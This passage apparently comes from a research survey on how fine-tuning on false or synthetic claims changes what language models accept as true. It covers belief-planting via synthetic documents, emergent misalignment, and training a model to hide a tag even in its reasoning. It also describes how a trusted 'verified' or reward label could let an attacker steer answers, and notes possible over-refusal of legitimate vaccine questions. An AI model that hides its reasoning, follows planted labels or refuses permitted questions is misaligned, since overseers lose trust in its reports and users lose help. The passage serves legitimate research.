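If the probe is accurate, training a model to assert a claim does not always make it accept the claim, even when the training text contains no disclaimer. A coherent story makes acceptance more likely. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment on pretence, the training text kept the instruction to pretend, so the model could learn to give false answers only when told to pretend. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models had no such cue, so they gave the false answers in ordinary conversation.

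It is less clear that asserting disbelieved claims causes the misalignment. The two experiments gave conflicting results with the truth probe. When the researchers changed one fact at a time, the probe still separated truth from falsehood in the most misaligned models. When they used graded wrong answers, the probe separated the two less well as the training answers got worse, even though misalignment was rising. The model may also have learned something about the kind of speaker who gives such answers. Someone who says that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico is probably joking or lying, and a model that learns to talk like that person could carry the attitude into other conversations. The fine-tuned models' activations shifted towards patterns associated with dishonesty and overconfidence, which is consistent with this explanation. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only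 Qwen and Gemma models, and did not try synthetic document fine-tuning.

### Beliefs that the training text hardly mentions

A model can pick up a belief from training text that almost never states it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a person's reactions stem from a few core beliefs about herself. Wu, Li and colleagues generated brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the perspective of a person who believes she is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They fine-tuned ten models on about 343 reactions for each of the six beliefs. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

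The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire about matters that the training data had not covered, such as how the speaker explains events and what she notices. Each question had six possible replies, one for each belief. The models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%. Training also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief on factual questions that both could answer correctly.

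Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in other ways to test whether it matters whose reactions they are. In Llama 3.1 8B, matching replies increased by 22 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies in a conversation, 16.5 points when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 points when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Attributing the sentences to someone else therefore weakened their effect but left at least half of it.

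"Belief" may be too strong a word for some of this, and Wu and colleagues use it only to mean a pattern of responses. The trained models changed their judgments about Sam, and about a stranger called Jordan, by about as much as their judgments about themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was also largely independent of the situation described. When the researchers corrected for how likely each reply was without a situation, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer matched the trained belief specifically. A general tendency to produce gloomy or cheerful sentences could explain part of the questionnaire results, but it would less easily explain why a model stopped answering a factual question.

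### Damage to a model's sense of what is real

Documents about invented things can also affect what a model says about other invented things. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents meant to teach them unusual behaviours, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. The documents mentioned companies, people and AI models that don't exist. The researchers then had the models complete sentences such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional".

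Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance. After fine-tuning on documents about neither, it gave them 55% and 53%. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. They measure it by the gap between the average probability the model gives to real things and the average it gives to things the researchers invented. That gap shrank from 87 percentage points to 31.

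The fine-tuned model seems to have become worse at telling real things from made-up ones, although these figures alone might suggest that it had begun to accept whatever it could represent. On the truth probes, the average probability for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. If the model had begun to accept everything, the probability for real things should not have fallen.

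The damage depends largely on when the training happens. Researchers usually fine-tune a finished chat model. Nutter and colleagues instead fine-tuned the version from before it had learned to hold conversations, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished model. With this method, the model's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose to only 25%, and its estimate for the Tyrell Corporation rose to only 18%. They also trained one model on the synthetic documents before training it on conversations. It treated the things invented in the documents as real (about 95%, compared with 53% for a model that had not seen the documents), but it was only 5 percentage points more likely than that model to call other made-up things real.

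So a model can accept what its training documents say and still distinguish fact from fiction in general. The model trained in the natural order also accepted such claims, which is evidence against acceptance being a side effect of damage to a chat model.

A marker at the start of every document also removed much of the drift, but it weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach. Similarly, when Sutradhar and Roger put the false claim in a tag before each training document, their model kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. Models fine-tuned on a single claim in the usual way lost that ability.

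### How far this supports the acceptance-first view

The acceptance-first view predicts that a model trained on a false claim will accept it by default, even if the claim comes with a disclaimer. This is roughly what happens with plausible claims. But the view is about understanding, and these models accepted the claims because training changed their weights.

The disclaimer experiments make it fairly clear that understanding a claim is not enough to make a model accept it. A model with frozen weights can read a document, understand the claim and the disclaimer, and report that the document is false. In training, the model processes the same words, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to make those words more likely. If understanding were enough, the model should have accepted the claim in both cases.

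A defender could answer that nobody can freeze a person's memory. Perhaps people store every claim they understand, and a stored claim counts as true unless it is labeled otherwise, as an untagged book does in Gilbert's library. The theory is then about storage, and the models give it some support, since their weights do seem to retain a claim more readily than its disclaimer. But Nadarevic and Bell found that people remember "true" and "false" labels about equally well, so people may not resemble the models in this respect.

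Models also accepted claims too slowly to fit Gilbert's theory. Slocum and colleagues' models usually began to accept a claim only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Penman taught a model about invented novelists with far fewer documents, but used a learning rate ten times higher than in the longer runs and still repeated each claim in several paraphrases. In the longer runs, the model started close to neutral and moved gradually towards the claims about Sheeran and the dentist. This looks more like the effect of repetition on people than automatic acceptance followed by rejection.

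The memory account also predicts that a trained model will remember the claim and forget the disclaimer. However, the disclaimers in Penman's experiment hardly slowed the drift at any stage of training, so there is no sign that the model first rejected the claims and later forgot why. The model may never have connected the disclaimer with the claim in its weights, much as Gilbert's participants may never have stored the word "false" when the tone interrupted them. Slocum and colleagues asked models to judge documents in their context, so their results don't show whether a trained model can still recall the disclaimer.

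## Training and design that keep representing apart from accepting

If training fails to connect a disclaimer with its claim, researchers could first teach the model what such a marker means. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tried this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using two invented tags, one for reliable sources and one for unreliable ones. They measured how far a model "internalises" a statement, which is close to acceptance. By their definition, a model that has internalised the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will tend to send a traveller to Rome to see it.

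### Tags that predict reliability

The main experiment used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and went as follows:

1. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra.
2. They wrote a definition for many of these aliases, stating whom the alias stood for, and put one of the two tags in front of it. The tags were also random strings.
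3. In the first stage, they fine-tuned the model on definitions along with questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers (xyz was a queen). Definitions with the unreliable tag never did. If one stated that "abc" was Socrates, the answers might place abc in the UK.
4. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Some had the reliable tag, some the unreliable one, and some a tag that the model had never seen.
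5. They then asked about the new aliases and counted how often the model's answers fitted the definitions.

The model's answers fitted a definition slightly more often when it had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one, and the difference was statistically significant. Yet the model had learned to predict the text of both kinds about equally well. It had learned the wording of the unreliable definitions but relied on them less, as the understanding-first view allows.

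The tag seems to have affected how the model learned, not just how it answered later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations during question answering, but it failed to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried. If the activations hold no trace of the tag, the model can't be looking up the source and then discounting the claim. The woman who bought shark cartilage remembered the claim but forgot why she had rejected it. This model may still treat a claim as somewhat less reliable even after losing the record of its source. However, a failed probe is only weak evidence, and the probe succeeded when the definitions put the alias before the tag.

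Some of the other results are less encouraging. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers don't know why. In another version, the tags were right only 95% of the time. The model followed the tags more than the facts, relying more on definitions tagged reliable that contradicted the answers than on definitions tagged unreliable that agreed with them.

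They also tried skipping the first stage and using "is" and "is not" as the tags, since the model already knew what these meant. The model then learned names better from "is" statements, but did no better on other questions, such as where the person lived. All of these experiments used artificial data, and the effect was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

### Website addresses and quality labels

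Web pages already come with a kind of tag, the address of the site. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put this address in front of each page for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Their main aim was efficiency, and a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

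The addresses also gave the researchers some control over the finished model. It answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when they put a trivia site's address before the questions, but 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. So the model had learned what kind of text to expect from each site. But Gao and colleagues didn't test whether it accepts claims from 4chan less readily than claims from an encyclopedia. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that an address mainly helps the model group pages by source. Grouping pages is a step towards source monitoring, but it gives the model no information about which group to trust. The last 10% of training could also weaken any effect the addresses have on what the model accepts, because the model then learns claims with no source attached.

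Labelling training text with its source can also make a model worse at inferring the source when the label is missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from several artificial grammars, with or without labels identifying the grammar. Given the first five symbols of a string and no label, the model trained without labels completed the string grammatically 81% of the time, and the model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the two did about equally well. A language model that always had a label during training might likewise struggle to recognise a short piece of satire without one.

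A more serious problem is that a model may follow the label instead of judging the claim. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "Reward: 5" always marked the correct option and "Reward: 0" marked the others. They then moved the high reward to a wrong option. The models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without the notes. Neither replacing "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" in training nor telling two of the models to ignore the notes made any real difference.

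When Jia and Wu removed the notes, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average, so a developer who tested them only without notes would have missed the problem. In a separate test on science questions, a model followed 95% of misplaced notes if the notes had always been right in training, but only 5% if they had been right half the time. A model doesn't need to use its own knowledge while a perfectly reliable label is there. Including some mistaken labels in training might keep the model using that knowledge, but it would also make the label less informative.

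These experiments recorded only which option the models chose, so the models may not have accepted the answers. But if a developer trained a model with a perfectly reliable "verified" tag, anyone who could add that tag to a false claim might control the model's answers.

### A tag that switches acceptance on

Sutradhar and Roger set out to build a tag that would make a model accept any claim placed inside it, so that researchers could study how the model behaves under a false belief without fine-tuning a new model for each claim. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, each preceded by its claim in the tag. They trained the model to predict the document but not the tag. Then they put new claims in the tag and asked the model about them.

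In 9% of its answers, the original model treated such a claim as true without mentioning the tag or the prompt. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000. The "false" signal from the Jacobian lens also nearly disappeared. At the end of the tag, the researchers counted how many of the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false" or "wrong". For false claims, the average count fell from 0.534 in the original model to 0.013 in the trained one, about the same as for true claims (0.010).

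The training seems to have made the models less suspicious of false statements in general, including those outside the tag. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. To limit such side effects, they had added ordinary requests to the training data, with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, along with the original model's answers. Without this extra data, the problem was far worse.

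The trained model still sometimes cited the tag as its source, so Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only when it treated the claim as true and never mentioned the tag, even in its reasoning. Their measure of belief used the same two criteria. They warn that the model may simply have learned to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believed. A higher score after this training is therefore weak evidence that the model accepted the claim.

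Evidence that played no part in the reward is more useful. The original model stuck to a false claim through two objections in fewer than 1% of conversations, compared with 47% after fine-tuning and 55% after the reward training. After the reward training, the model gave up a claim more often when the lens showed a stronger "false" signal for it, so the lens still carried some information. Fine-tuning had a different effect on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It treated about 90% of the claims as true but usually named their source when it did so, omitting it in at most 20% of cases. Sutradhar and Roger count naming the source as a failure, but it is a success for anyone who wants a model to keep track of where a claim came from.

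A tag with the opposite purpose would let a model learn what a document states without accepting it. The tag would have to work for claims in the training text, since models without special training usually attribute a claim in the prompt to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that training on about a hundred different claims might be enough for the tag to start working on new ones, and that training on thousands would make it work more often. The tag should also mark some true claims, because a tag that appeared only on falsehoods would teach the model to believe the opposite of whatever it marked instead of leaving the matter open.

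The training data would also need questions about the same subjects without the tag, answered as the model would have answered them before. In the toy log-odds model, such documents stopped the claim from spreading to untagged text. The developers shouldn't reward the model for expressing doubt, because it could learn the phrases without the attitude. They could instead reward it for doing well on tasks that depend on the claim, and save the probes and challenges for testing.

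### Personas

A model can also learn to voice a claim as someone else's. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, its truth-probe readings for the figures' false beliefs barely moved, and it usually dropped those beliefs when challenged. They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely, using the Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice as their example. They also tested Open Character Training, a more thorough method that uses a written description of the character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer the character's answers to its own, and then trains it on self-descriptions in character.

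| Training | Rise in probe score of false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because its claims are not a historical figure's beliefs and its probe score covers only denials of atrocities and praise for those who committed them. The model was trained on bad medical advice, which makes the result on these claims more surprising. Persona fine-tuning changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true, whereas the bad advice changed both. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, since a model trained to play a character with the same recipe and as many examples as the misaligned model still changed less.

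Training a character deeply enough may change what the model itself accepts. Open Character Training made Llama defend the figures' false beliefs about as often as the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, and deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

Personas are also limited as a way to store new claims. Llama already contained rough information about Darwin's beliefs, and Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning mainly led it to use a character it had already learned. The pretence experiment similarly left unclear how much the model had learned. The researchers also left the role-play instruction in place during the tests, so the results don't show what the model would do after the role ended.

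### False claims paired with corrections

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose training models on small amounts of labelled misinformation. They collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They mixed these pairs with about 30,000 ordinary questions and answers, making the pairs 5% of the data, and fine-tuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture.

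The models' average rejection rate for 200 false claims they had not trained on rose from 46% to 76%. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40% to 52.5%. Models trained only on health claims rejected 84% of other false health claims and 65% of false claims about politics and science, so they had learned more than a list of falsehoods. Including a larger share of the pairs in the training data brought smaller gains and some harm. At 20%, one model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.4% to 55.2%.

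This method trains the model to respond to a false claim by rejecting or correcting it, whereas training on a document with a disclaimer teaches the model to write the claim along with the warning. This difference may explain why labels help with this method but do so little in documents with disclaimers.

The results don't show that the models became better at telling true claims from false ones. A model that had only become more likely to answer "false" would also reject more falsehoods and do better on TruthfulQA. People show a similar shift, guessing "false" more often after seeing mostly false advertising claims. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a model might start refusing legitimate questions about vaccines, but they don't report how often the models rejected true claims. They also compared the trained models only with the originals, not with models trained on the same corrections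 without the false claims, so the study doesn't show whether the false claims were needed.

### Storing claims outside the weights

A developer can also try to keep factual claims out of the weights, instead of teaching a model to treat some of its training text differently. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced a design in which a model looks up facts in an external database. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues developed it further in *Co-LMLM* (2026). Their software marks the factual parts of each training document, such as "Paris" in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The model is trained to predict the rest of the sentence but not the marked words. It also learns to produce a special marker wherever a fact should go. The software then searches the database, using the model's activations at that point as the query, and inserts the closest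 match. Each database entry links to the document it came from.

Feldman and colleagues switched the store off to measure how much knowledge remained in the weights. A model with 360 million parameters correctly completed 47% of a set of factual statements with the store on and 27% with it off. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, completed 46%. The design therefore moved much of the knowledge out of the weights, but not all of it. Deleting entries from the store made the model forget the corresponding facts with no further training and no loss of general ability.

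In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) adapted existing Qwen models to use a structured knowledge base in a similar way. If the knowledge base contradicts what the model learned earlier, the model writes what the knowledge base contains. That makes outdated facts easy to fix, but if someone enters Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, the model will probably write that the tower is in Rome.

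These designs move claims to a place where people can inspect and correct them, but the model still relies on whatever it retrieves, so they don't separate representing a claim from accepting it. The link to a source helps a person check an answer, but in Feldman and colleagues' design the software gives the model only the retrieved words, without their source. Neither group tested entries that were disputed or came from an unreliable source.

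Memory systems for AI agents come closer to source monitoring. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a system that saves the original conversation unchanged, derives claims from it, and links each claim to the passage that supports it. If a user writes a short story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the system can trace that claim back to the story. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it correctly answered 90% of the questions in a benchmark on long conversations. But Joshi points out that a link to a source doesn't make a claim true, and the benchmark tests whether the system remembers what people said, not whether it relies on claims it should doubt.

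Other systems restrict what the agent can put in an answer. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) requires stored evidence for every claim in an answer. In *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), an agent's statements about its own past must pass a check that they are supported by evidence, up to date and permitted. These restrictions separate storing a claim from asserting it. But acceptance also affects actions, so an agent barred from writing that the tower is in Rome could still book a flight there unless the same check covers bookings.

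All these systems also depend on the model using information about a claim's source sensibly, and models are bad at this. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how much models changed their answers after reading a claim was almost uncorrelated with the reliability of its source (0.03). When the models had to rate each source first, the changes had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with actual reliability. The models used their ratings to some extent, but the ratings were poor. Larger and newer models did no better on the measures of reliability.

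Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't solve the problem. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models shifted towards a source's answer to a multiple-choice question even when told that the source was right 0% of the time. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers gave models a trustworthy and an untrustworthy source and told them to ignore the untrustworthy one when writing a summary. None of the models did so consistently.

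### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it separates | How researchers measured it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability tags (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | Learning a definition from relying on it | Answers to new questions about aliases | Realistic documents and claims |
| Website addresses (Gao and colleagues) | Text from different sites | Benchmark scores with different addresses | Whether the model accepts less from unreliable sites |
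| Labels on answers (Jia and Wu) | Nothing, since the label overrides the model's knowledge | Choices after the label moved to a wrong option | Whether the model accepts what it chooses |
| A tag that switches acceptance on (Sutradhar and Roger) | Claims inside the tag from claims outside it, imperfectly | Tasks, challenges and the Jacobian lens | A tag that withholds acceptance |
| Persona fine-tuning (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Asserting a claim from accepting it | Truth probes, challenges and later reasoning | Claims new to the model, and behaviour after the role ends |
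| Corrections (Raza and colleagues) | Recognising a false claim from endorsing it | Rejection of new false claims, and TruthfulQA | Rejection of true claims |
| External fact stores (Feldman and colleagues) | Facts from weights, in part | Scores with and without the store, and deletion | False or disputed entries |
| Agent memory with sources (Joshi) | What someone said from what the system concluded | Questions about long conversations | Whether the agent acts on doubtful claims |

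The reliability tags and the external stores could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A store keeps the source available, which the tags may not, and the two-stage training gives a model some practice in relying on one source more than another. A researcher could put conflicting claims from several sources in a store, show the model the source of each claim, and train it on tasks where relying on the better source usually, but not always, helps. The exceptions matter because Jia and Wu's models followed the label almost every time when it had always been right. The researcher would then test the model on new sources and claims, asking it both to report what an unreliable source had stated and to complete a task in which relying on that statement would be a mistake.
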